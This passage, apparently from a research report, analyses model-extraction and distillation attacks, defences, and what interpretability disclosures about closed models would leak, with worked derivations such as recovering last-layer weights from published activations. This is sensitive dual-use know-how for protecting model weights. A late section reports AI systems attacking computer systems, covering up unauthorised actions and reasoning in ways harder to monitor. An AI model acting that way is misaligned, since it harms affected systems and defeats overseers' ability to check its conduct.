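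Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the $10 to $50 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, each trillion would cost $10 million to $50 million. Anthropic's prices differ and distillers may pay less than the list price, but the figures suggest that distillers were willing to pay a lot for the data.

Distillation remains a useful baseline despite the reduction, which applies only to reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Copiers can still train on answers and summaries. In Anthropic's experiment, a student model trained on summaries solved 71.8% of the problems. If that result is typical, even perfect protection of the full reasoning would lower a copier's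 score by only 8.6 points.

The remaining 1 to 10 percent could also be a lot of data. Alibaba's alleged campaign involved 151 million exchanges in three months. A similar campaign reduced to that share would still collect between 1.5 million and 15 million. The upper figure is close to the total for all three laboratories in the February account, which Anthropic called industrial in scale at the time.

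A provider can also measure only the extraction it recognises. If a copier found a way to make its collection of reasoning look like ordinary use, the measured amount of extraction would fall even though the true amount had not.

Copiers keep the answers they have already collected. They can also buy conversations from third parties, which Martindale considers harder to stop than direct attacks, or copy a different model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. 许 reports that Anthropic urged other providers to build similar defences for this reason.

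Because of Anthropic's defences, rivals can no longer easily get Claude's full reasoning, one input to distillation, through the API. Anything that would reveal that reasoning therefore has a higher marginal leakage. The baseline changes much less for a rival that would accept a somewhat weaker student model or a different teacher.

### Whether a defence against one attack works against others

Besides comparing attacks, Liu and colleagues tested ten defences, this time with Qwen models as teacher and student. Some defences try to detect suspicious queries, some alter the answers to make them worse training data, and others try to identify a copy after someone has trained it.

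Their success depended mostly on the attack. The clearest contrast is between SeqKD, which asks ordinary questions from a fixed collection, and QEDKS, which generates its own questions from templates and then asks follow-ups:

| Defence | Against SeqKD | Against QEDKS |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious queries (two of three methods) | mostly failed | worked |
| Altering answers to weaken the student (ADS) | little effect | weakened the student |
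| Hiding a signal in answers that the student inherits (GINSEW) | no usable signal | clearest signal |
| Testing whether a finished model is a copy (DuFFin) | unreliable | worked |

All four rows show the same pattern, and the attack that got past the defences is also the simplest. A researcher who tested these defences only on QEDKS would have concluded that they largely prevented distillation. One method of altering answers, Trace Rewriting, weakened students more consistently, but only modestly.

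The results give reason for caution about the agencies' advice that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. An alteration that spoils the data for one training method may leave it usable for another, and the company can't see which method the copier uses. If the company suspects the wrong person, it also gives a legitimate customer a worse answer.

Real providers can use more evidence than the benchmark's query detectors, which saw only the text of the questions. Anthropic also looks at payment details, timing and connections between accounts, and it caught several campaigns because thousands of accounts were behaving alike. A copier who needs only a few thousand ordinary-looking questions would leave much less of this evidence than one who needs millions.

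A defence that checks whether a suspected copy responds like the teacher could also miss a student that has acquired much the same skills, and so fail to protect what the developer cares about. The six attacks ranked differently on accuracy than on fidelity, the similarity of the student's responses to the teacher's. The Model Leeching attack nearly matched the best accuracy but scored only 0.07 for fidelity, against 0.34 for SeqKD, because it trained the student on short extracted answers.

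### What theory says about copying behaviour

Jagielski and colleagues proved that no general method can extract every network with few queries. This is a worst-case result, so language models might still have some structure that makes them easier to copy. Two proofs show that certain kinds of structure would be enough.

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, consider a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. A tiny version might look like this:

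| Beginning | "sleeps" | "barks" | "purrs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My cat" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "My dog" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "My pet" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last row is the average of the two above it, so the table has a rank of two. Someone who knows the rows for "My cat" and "My dog" can average them to get the row for "My pet". A real table would have too many rows and columns to write down, but if its rank is low, a small number of rows determines all the others.

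Liu and Moitra proved that an attacker can learn any such model by repeatedly choosing a beginning and receiving one randomly sampled continuation. If the rank is $S$, the vocabulary has $O$ tokens and the texts are $T$ tokens long, the attack needs a number of queries and an amount of computation that are polynomial in

$$S,\; O,\; T \text{ and } 1/\eta.$$

With probability $1 - \eta$, the copy differs from the original by at most $\eta$ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of texts. The proof covers hidden Markov models, an older kind of language model that moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states.

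The attacker needs only text, which APIs still return. But the theorem assumes that the table of probabilities has low rank, which doesn't fit transformers well. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) observe in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that modern models have much more structure in their logits than in their probabilities.

They therefore use a table of logits. Each row is again a beginning $h$, such as "Once upon a time". Each column combines a continuation $f$, such as "there was a", with a possible next token $z$, such as "bear". In this example, the entry is the logit of "bear" after "Once upon a time there was a", minus the average logit of all tokens at that point. A model has logit rank $d$ if every such table has rank at most $d$, for any choice of beginnings and continuations.

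This is a much stronger condition than the one behind the 2024 attacks. Those attacks used only the logits for the token immediately after the prompt, and the shape of the last layer guarantees that the rank of those logits can't exceed the model's width. A transformer's design doesn't guarantee the same limit once the table includes tokens after every possible continuation, but experiments have found that real models come close to having low logit rank.

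Golowich and colleagues proved that an attacker can copy a model of approximately low logit rank using a polynomial number of queries. They ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a very small model trained on children's stories. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences, such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper."

Real models don't fit the pattern as closely as the proof requires. The proof assumes that the error of the best rank-$d$ approximation shrinks like $1/d^{C}$ for some sufficiently large constant $C$, but in the open model OLMo2-1b, the researchers measured a decline of about $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. If $C$ were 2, multiplying it by about 1.4 would be enough.

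A polynomial number of queries can also be very large. With a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and texts of 1,000 tokens, an attack that needed only $S \times O \times T$ queries would take 100 billion, and neither paper gives a bound that low. Distillation as companies practise it has no such guarantees, but it gets useful results from far fewer queries because the student already models language well.

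Golowich and colleagues assume a kind of access that is less realistic than they suggest. Their attacker can submit any text and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. They describe this kind of query as common and say that many APIs support it, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned the full list even in early 2024. Providers have since restricted the features that let attackers reconstruct it. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the proof requires 100,000 numbers from every query, while OpenAI's API returns at most 20.

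## Experiments that measured what explanations add to extraction

If a service explains each of its model's answers, someone copying the model can use the explanations as extra training data or as a guide to what to ask next. Researchers have measured how much this helps, mostly on small models that classify images or rows of a table.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) provided the first clear measurement. It studied services that explain a prediction with its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input number. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier, are a common way to display gradients.

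### How gradients reveal weights

One gradient is enough to recover the weights of a linear model. For example, $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ has the gradient $(3, -2)$ at every input.

A network with a layer of ReLU units takes more work. Milli and colleagues write it as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \, \mathrm{ReLU}(A_i \cdot x),$$

where $h$ is the number of units, $A_i$ contains the incoming weights of unit $i$, and $w_i$ is its outgoing weight. Each unit has a flat boundary where $A_i \cdot x = 0$, and together these boundaries divide the possible inputs into regions. Within a region the same units are on, so the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient is constant. At a boundary, one unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps by that unit's weights, $w_i A_i$.

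Take a network with two inputs and two units:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$$

At the input $(1, 0)$ both units are on, so the gradient is $(3, 1) + (1, -2) = (4, -1)$. At $(1, 1)$ the second unit is off, so the gradient is $(3, 1)$. The two gradients differ by $(1, -2)$, the second unit's weights.

An attacker starts with two points that have different gradients and repeatedly halves the distance between them until probably only one boundary separates them. The gradient changes in the same way across that boundary whether a unit with weights $(1, -2)$ switches off or one with weights $(-1, 2)$ switches on, so the attacker works out the signs from the network's outputs at another $2h$ points.

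Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees gradients can recover a functionally equivalent network in about $h \log h$ queries, where $h$ is the number of hidden units. An attacker who sees only predictions needs at least about $dh$ queries, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 100 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants, that is about 460 queries with gradients and 100,000 without.

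Extraction takes fewer queries with gradients because each gradient contains 1,000 numbers here, so 460 of them contain 460,000 numbers, more than 100,000 predictions do. An attacker who receives very precise numerical predictions can calculate the gradients without an explanation service, by changing each input slightly and seeing how the output changes. Milli and colleagues proved that their algorithm still works this way, with about $d$ times as many queries. For this kind of network, gradients greatly reduce the number of queries needed but don't reveal anything an attacker couldn't calculate from precise predictions.

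### Copying image classifiers

The same researchers also tested a simpler method that works on any type of network. They trained a copy $\hat{f}$ to match both the predictions and the gradients of the target $f$, by minimising

$$\ell(x) = \left\| \nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat{f}(x) \right\|^2 + \lambda \, \ell_M(x),$$

where $\ell_M$ measures the difference between the two models' predictions and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. For comparison, they trained another copy on $\ell_M$ alone. Both copies had the same design as the target and learned from images drawn from the same set, so this is close to a direct measurement of marginal leakage.

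A convolutional network, a standard design for images, had learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. The saving was smaller for the largest networks:

| Target | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | about 1,000-fold |
| Two-layer and convolutional networks, MNIST | about 100-fold |
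| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | at least 100-fold |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 (larger networks), CIFAR-10 | about 10-fold |

Here, too, each gradient contains more numbers than a prediction. Ten gradients for 784-pixel images contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions contain 10,000 if each gives a probability for all ten digits. By this count, the two copies learned from similar amounts of information.

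The attacker's prior knowledge also mattered. Gradients helped very little when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, but they cut the number of queries tenfold when a VGG11 copied a ResNet-18. Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise instead. On the MNIST convolutional network, the copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 noise queries with gradients, compared with 71% after 10,000 without them.

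### Copying a model without any data

*MEGEX* (2021) describes an attacker who has no images and has to invent them. The attacker trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images on which the copy and the target disagree, and the copy learns to agree with the target on those images. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement $\ell$ changes when the image $x$ changes:

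$$\nabla_x \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{f}} \, \nabla \hat{f}(x) + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f} \, \nabla f(x)$$

The attacker can calculate everything in this formula except $\nabla f(x)$, the target's gradient. Earlier attacks estimated its effect by sending slightly altered versions of each image, but a service that explains its predictions with raw gradients returns the gradient itself.

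According to Oksuz and colleagues, who cite a later version of the study, the attack without explanations took 20 million queries to produce a copy with 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With gradients, the attack reached the same accuracy in 2.5 million queries and 91.6% in 20 million. At an illustrative $1 per thousand queries, gradients would cut the bill for 81.1% accuracy from $20,000 to $2,500.

The comparison used closely matched networks and training settings, but the baseline may have been too weak. The 81.1% comes from a rerun of an earlier attack, for which its developers had reported 88.1%. Measured against 88.1%, the gain at 20 million queries falls from 10.5 percentage points to 3.5. The eightfold saving in queries would probably shrink too, because the attack with gradients would need more queries to reach 88.1% than to reach 81.1%.

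Real services often process gradients to make them easier for people to read. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of several noisy versions of an image. Integrated Gradients averages them along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the pixel values. A follow-up in Japanese, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai's *MEGEX* (2022), tested both on three sets of images:

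- On CIFAR-10, only raw gradients worked well. The copy reached about 60% accuracy with the smoothest version of SmoothGrad and about 40% with less smoothing or with Integrated Gradients.
- On Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients, but Integrated Gradients did not.
- On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, every method worked about equally well. So did an attack whose generator never learned anything, so the explanations added little or nothing there.

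The attack using Integrated Gradients failed on CIFAR-10, although an attacker can in theory recover the raw gradients by comparing the explanations of two almost identical images. This works only if both images lie in the same linear region of the network, and Miura and colleagues suspect that these regions are too small in deep networks. They suggest that processing an explanation for human readers may remove the information needed for an attack.

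However, a competent attacker will ignore smoothed gradients if they make the copy worse than estimated gradients do. The marginal leakage from the smoothed gradients is then zero rather than negative, and the service is as easy to copy as one without explanations.

Milli's team found almost no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients. This may be because they trained their copy on real images and used gradients only as an extra training target, whereas the attack without data needs gradients to generate its images.

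### Explanations as a training target

Several later attacks follow the same plan as Milli's formula with other types of explanation. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes their common aim as matching both the target's predictions and its explanations. For instance, a copy that learns to recognise dogs also learns to base its answer on the same part of the picture as the target does.

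The cleanest of these comparisons is a 2022 study in which Yan and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers with and without explanations, using the same experimental design. Oksuz and colleagues report that explanations raised accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 types of object instead of ten. These appear to be the best results from the four types of explanation tested, so a typical gain would be smaller. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST may be small partly because those datasets are easy enough to learn from predictions alone.

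Explanations can also help an attacker copy a network that classifies graphs, such as the structures of molecules. In a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, explanations that highlight the important parts of a graph raised the copy's fidelity by 11.59 points on one dataset. The gain varied with the network's design and the type of explanation.

Attackers can get some of this benefit even when the provider doesn't offer explanations. In another study by Yan's team, attackers who worked out explanations from the target's ordinary predictions kept part of the advantage. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also mentions an explanation-based attack that worked equally well on models that don't offer explanations.

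A third study from the same team compared its attack with two older ones that used no explanations. The new attack outperformed both, but it differed from them in other ways too, so the improvement can't all be credited to the explanations. When Oksuz and colleagues added noise to the explanations as a defence, the copy's accuracy changed by at most 0.65 points. They take this as a sign that the noise left enough structure for the attack to use, but accuracy would also have barely changed if the explanations had contributed very little.

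### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have led to a different decision. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who earns more than $32,000 and refuses an applicant who earns $30,000. The explanation "you would have been approved with $32,001" reveals the model's threshold in one query. If the threshold could be any whole number of dollars up to $100,000, someone who saw only approvals and refusals would need about 17 queries to find it by repeatedly halving the range.

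*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) trained copies on both the original inputs and their counterfactuals. On Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income from census records, the copy reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries. The attacker knew how common each value of each feature was, but not how the features were related. According to Oksuz and colleagues' summary of the study, even an attacker who knew nothing about the data could do better with this attack than with an older one that used no counterfactuals but had full knowledge of the data and eight times as many labels.

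That comparison changed several things at once, but most of the changes favoured the attack without explanations. If the older attack was otherwise competent, the result may understate how much the counterfactuals helped. A 2024 study by Ezzeddine and colleagues also suggests that the counterfactuals themselves help. When the researchers generated them with a method that protects private data, the copy's agreement with the target fell towards the level reached without counterfactuals.

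With more precise counterfactuals, an attacker can recover some simple models exactly. Khouna and colleagues (2025) did this for decision trees, which make a series of yes-or-no checks, and for random forests, which combine many trees. Their method often needed far fewer queries than an older one. But the method requires the service to return the closest counterfactual within any range of inputs the attacker chooses, and *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that real services rarely allow this.

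### Explanations that attackers can calculate themselves

Magara and colleagues re-examined *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), an attack on simple classifiers of tabular data that Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday developed before writing their review. The attack uses two popular explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. LIME also ranks the features, but first divides each numerical feature into ranges, so an explanation might be that rainfall between 60 and 95 millimetres counted in favour of rice. The attack changes the most important features a little at a time and trains a copy of the classifier on the answers. With LIME, it also uses the edges of the ranges, such as 60 and 95, to decide which values to try.

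*AUTOLYCUS* needed only 100 queries to make a very similar copy of one model trained on breast cancer data. On images, LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels didn't give the attack enough information. This is plausible because changing one pixel rarely changes what a picture shows.

The original study compared its results with figures from other papers, so it couldn't separate the value of the explanations from that of the new search method. The 2025 survey still lists it among the advances showing that explanation-guided attacks make extraction much more effective. Magara and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time, on six datasets and five types of classifier.

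They first replaced SHAP's ranking of features with a random choice. Compared with the random choice, SHAP's ranking changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points across the 30 combinations, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to 1.35. LIME's ranking did no better. The rankings had large effects in both directions on individual models, but there was no rule for predicting which models a ranking would make easier to copy.

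The edges of LIME's ranges were much more useful, raising fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 40.9 points for one model of crop data. But by default, LIME places these edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, the three values that divide it into four equal parts. These values don't depend on the model, so anyone with similar data can calculate them.

The table shows the fidelity of copies made with different versions of the attack:

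| Version of the attack | Crop data, logistic regression | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 38.9% | 68.8% |
| Provider's ranking only | 39.5% | 69.6% |
| Provider's ranking and range edges | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| Attacker's own range edges, no explanations | 82.3% | 76.8% |
| Own edges and a better search, no explanations | 91.6% | 80.1% |

LIME's full explanations seem to add 41.5 points for the crop model compared with the first row, but they add nothing compared with the fourth. The attacker in the fourth row needed very little data, since range edges calculated from one example of each crop were almost as useful as the provider's own.

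The provider's edges helped attackers who had poor data. When attackers had examples of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 digits in another dataset, they scored an average of 5.4 points higher with the provider's edges than with their own. The marginal leakage of the same explanation therefore ranged from nothing to several points, depending on what the attacker already had.

Magara and colleagues also corrected a bias in the original study, which had trained several copies in each test and reported the one that agreed best with the target. They reported the average instead. Their own attack, in the last row of the table, did worse than the original attack on data made up of categories rather than measurements, and it could also do worse when it had only 100 queries.

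### Carrying the results over to language models

All 13 extraction studies in Oksuz and colleagues' review targeted models of images, tables or graphs, and none attacked a language model. The review includes work up to 2 August 2026 and describes text and language-model explanations as sparsely covered. Magara's later experiments used only tables. So none of these studies measured how much a language model's activations, features or attributions (scores for how much each token mattered) would help someone copy it. The closest comparison is Anthropic's experiment with reasoning traces, but those are text, which a student model can learn to write.

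Milli's theorem doesn't apply to language models. Its algorithm moves two inputs closer and closer together, but a customer can't send a token halfway between "Paris" and "Rome". The theorem also covers only one layer of ReLU units and requires their weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more units than inputs. The feed-forward layers of LLaMA 3 8B have 3.5 times as many units as inputs.

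Training a copy to match gradients doesn't require such precise control over the inputs, but it is harder with language models than with image classifiers. Two image classifiers receive the same pixels, so their gradients are directly comparable. A language model turns each token into a vector that it learned during training, and its gradients are in the coordinates of those vectors. A copy whose vectors had a different number of dimensions couldn't match these gradients without some way to translate between the two. Returning one score per token would avoid this problem, but each explanation would then contain far fewer numbers.

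The benefit may be smaller still for larger models. In Milli's experiments, the saving fell from 1,000-fold for the simplest network to 10-fold for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. LLaMA 7B has roughly 600 times as many. But the networks also differed in design, so these few results aren't enough to predict the saving for a language model.

Gradients contain a lot of information, which is a reason not to assume that the saving would disappear. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a model with a width of 4,096, a full gradient contains about 4.1 million numbers, while an API that returns 20 log-probabilities at each position gives 20,000. Nobody has shown how to use the extra numbers to make a better copy of a language model, but a provider that offered raw gradients for any prompt would be taking a real risk.

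Most published interpretability research is a fixed document or file, and many of the attacks above wouldn't work with one. The attacks without data, for example, need a gradient for each new image that the generator produces. But a fixed file can still help an attacker. In Milli's main experiments, the attacker picked images at random rather than in response to earlier answers, so ten published gradients, together with their images and predictions, would have been just as useful as ten queries to a live service. A file of raw activations with the prompts that produced them is similar, because a student could try to match the activations as well as the answers. A circuit diagram or a written description of a feature gives a student much less to match.

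A developer could measure this on an open-weight model before publishing anything about a closed one. The developer would train the same student three times on the same teacher's answers: once on the answers alone, once with the teacher's activations added, and once with activations from an unrelated open model. The third student corresponds to Magara's attacker, who calculates the range edges without the provider's help. If the second and third students did equally well, and better than the first, activations would be useful for training, but a rival wouldn't need the developer's.

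## What published internals of closed models add to query access

Developers have published a good deal about the internals of closed language models, so one can compare these disclosures with what customers could learn by querying the same models. The comparison can establish which facts each publication revealed and whether any known attack could recover them. It doesn't produce a single score for marginal leakage, since that would require training a copy with and without each publication.

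### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, two months after the attacks on the last layer became public, Anthropic published a study of a model that its customers were using at the time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. They recorded the vector $x$ that passes from one layer to the next halfway through the model, and approximated it as a weighted sum of $F$ fixed directions:

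$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on the current token, and $b$ is a constant vector. The directions are the columns of a $d \times F$ matrix called the decoder, where $d$ is the model's width. Training penalises the approximation error, and also penalises the total strength of the features so that only a few are active at once.

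The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were.

Anthropic published examples of what the features respond to. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other bridges and monuments. Readers could look up texts that activated it, with colours marking its strength at each token. Some of the other features represent deception, sycophancy and security flaws in code. The researchers also changed the strength of features and found that this changed Claude's behaviour.

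The paper also gives a fairly complete recipe for its method, including the training objective, the strength of the penalty, and how the best number of features grows with the computing budget. A rival could apply this to its own model without knowing anything about Claude, so the recipe may have been more useful to competitors than any of the findings about Claude.

Templeton and colleagues say that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", so they did not report the model's size, left the units off certain plots, and used a simplified tokenizer. They give the width only as a letter and identify the layer only as the middle one. Outsiders discussing the paper were still guessing the width, with figures from about 8,000 to an upper limit of 30,000. The decoder evidently stayed private, since anyone who had it could have counted its rows to find the width.

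Leaving units off a plot may look excessive, but it can protect the width. An autoencoder with $F$ features has about $2dF$ weights. By a common rule of thumb, training costs about six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, so $N$ examples cost about

$$C \approx 12\, d\, F\, N.$$

If a plot showed that a dictionary with 1,048,576 features had used $1.03 \times 10^{20}$ operations on a billion examples, one could calculate a width of about 8,200. (The operation and example counts are invented.) The coloured examples would also reveal something about the real tokenizer, because they show where each token begins and ends.

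### Findings about closed models, files for open ones

Anthropic has continued to publish on its closed models. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the interpretability team's feed, lists these among the later papers:

- *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) investigates the mechanisms that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses in a variety of contexts.
- *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) finds representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that causally influence its outputs.
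- *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) finds that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing.

These are claims about how the models work, and queries alone would have trouble establishing them.

A customer who noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sounded anxious in certain conversations could measure through the API how often this happened. But the API provides no way to turn an internal representation of anxiety up or down, so the customer could only guess whether such a representation was the cause.

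Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators disclose much more about open models than about closed ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) identifies individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by layer and number. For instance, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 makes the token "John" more likely both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John. Anyone can download the model and check this. From the same description of a neuron in a closed model, readers would learn that the model had at least 28 layers and at least 2,760 neurons in that layer.

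Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this division too when they released natural language autoencoders for open models but not for Claude. There is a strong reason to withhold the ones for Claude, because both halves of such an autoencoder start as copies of the model under study. Their files would therefore contain modified versions of Claude's weights, and a rival with those files would have something close to the model itself. A sparse autoencoder doesn't carry this risk because it has its own weights.

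A developer that kept the files private but used them to answer questions would still reveal a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the explanations to AI agents and had them find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the explanations, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Outsiders with the same tool might therefore discover things that a developer had trained into a closed model, which the developer may consider more sensitive than the model's width.

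*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. Anthropic's team announced a shift towards nearer-term safety work a year later.

Lindsey gives reasons for the change that also affect what Anthropic is likely to disclose. One is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Customers would struggle to check OpenAI's finding because they don't see the full reasoning.

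Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey wants them to explain the causes clearly to the public. If this continues, more disclosures will probably be accounts of particular incidents. A rival could learn from such an account which training decisions went wrong, even if it included no numbers from inside the model.

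### Seven kinds of secret

The table compares what queries and publications can reveal. The prices for newer attacks assume $1 per million tokens, as before.

| Secret | By query in early 2024 | By query now | Publication that would reveal it | What the publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Exact, for $200 to $800 (GPT-3.5) | Typically within 30% on open models, for $400,000, if the API returns log-probabilities | Any file of directions, probes or activations from between the layers | The exact number, free |
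| Depth | Not recovered | Average error of about 50%, and only with an estimate of the width | A tool for every layer, or a statement such as "layer 20 of 40" | The exact number |
| Last-layer weights | Recovered in unknown coordinates | No method shown for APIs without logit bias | Final-layer activations, if the rival also has the logits | The developer's own coordinates |
| Inner-layer directions | Not recovered | Not recovered | A sparse-autoencoder decoder or an inner-layer probe | The directions themselves |
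| Activations on given inputs | Final layer only, in unknown coordinates | Final layer only, where an API still allows the 2024 method | A file of raw activations | Exact values, at any layer the developer includes |
| Claims about internal mechanisms | Guesses from behaviour | Guesses from behaviour | Research papers and incident reports | Evidence from changing the model's internals |
| Behaviour | Yes | Yes, apart from most hidden reasoning | Examples in any of these | Little, unless customers can't use the model or see the behaviour |

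A sparse-autoencoder decoder appears in two rows of the table because it reveals both the model's width and directions at an inner layer. The width is the number of rows in the decoder, and customers could learn the width of the GPT-3.5 models for at most $800. The directions are the decoder's columns, and neither the 2024 attacks nor NightVision, the newer attack on restricted APIs, recovers any of them. The cryptanalytic attacks that do reach inner layers have worked on small networks, not on a production model behind an API.

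The decoder would also be a very large file. If Claude 3 Sonnet had a width of 8,192, which is only a guess, the decoder for 34 million features would contain about 275 billion numbers. That is more than four times the number of weights in LLaMA 65B.

A rival would have trouble using these directions, though. If it had the direction for security flaws in code, it would still need Claude's middle-layer activations to find out whether Claude had detected a flaw in a program, and the API doesn't return those. To make Claude more sensitive to flaws, it would have to add the direction to those activations, which the API doesn't allow either. The rival could measure the angles between directions to learn which concepts Claude represents in similar ways, but it isn't obvious how that would help anyone build a better model.

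Someone who had stolen Claude's weights could immediately use the same directions, taken from a published decoder, to monitor or steer the model. They could also train a new dictionary themselves, so the published decoder would mainly save them computing time.

The published charts of feature strengths contain much less information than the activations they come from. A chart typically shows how one feature responds to a piece of text. To rebuild an approximate activation, a rival would need the strength of every active feature on a given token and the direction of each. With the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the result would still miss up to 35% of the variance in the activations.

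Claims about mechanisms are the hardest to judge. OpenAI could confirm a model's width, but Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. They also warn against reading too much into a feature for deception, because a model can represent lying without lying. A rival who learns of such a feature knows that the developer found something interpretable, and perhaps that the search is worth repeating, but still lacks a dependable account of how Claude decides what to say.

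### Final-layer activations would reveal the exact last layer

Some disclosures reveal more when a rival combines them with queries. The clearest case is a hypothetical attack derived here from the formula $Q = WH$, which Carlini and colleagues published. No one has carried out this attack on a production model.

The 2024 attack recovers the last layer only as $WG$, because it knows the logits $Q$ but not the internal vectors $H$. Now suppose the developer publishes the final internal vectors for $d$ prompts, none of which is a combination of the others. Then $H$ is a square matrix with an inverse, and a rival with the logits for the same prompts can calculate

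$$W = Q H^{-1}.$$

The unknown $G$ has disappeared. In the four-token model from earlier, the first and third prompts had internal vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$ and logits $(1,0,1,2)$ and $(1,2,3,0)$. So

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and

$$Q H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

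This is exactly the $W$ that the example started with.

A 2021 study by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, which Carlini and colleagues cite, is a precedent for this kind of calculation. It covered models made from a public encoder and a private last layer. An attacker who has the encoder can compute the internal vectors for any input, so the researchers could extract the private layer. Releasing a closed model's internal vectors would put a rival in a similar position for the prompts whose vectors were published.

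With log-probabilities in place of logits, one thing remains undetermined, because each prompt's list is off by an unknown constant. After the rival subtracts each list's average, as before, the two lists are $(0,-1,0,1)$ and $(-0.5,0.5,1.5,-1.5)$. The same calculation then gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.25 \\ -1 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & -1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is too low by the same vector, $(1, 0.25)$. More prompts wouldn't help, because each one adds its own unknown constant. But the missing vector doesn't affect the model's behaviour, because adding it to every row shifts all the logits of a prompt by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

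For a model with a width of 4,096, the published file would need only 4,096 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 16.8 million numbers, as many as $G$ contains. At 16 bits per number, that is about 34 megabytes, so a developer could easily publish enough vectors by accident in the supporting data for a paper.

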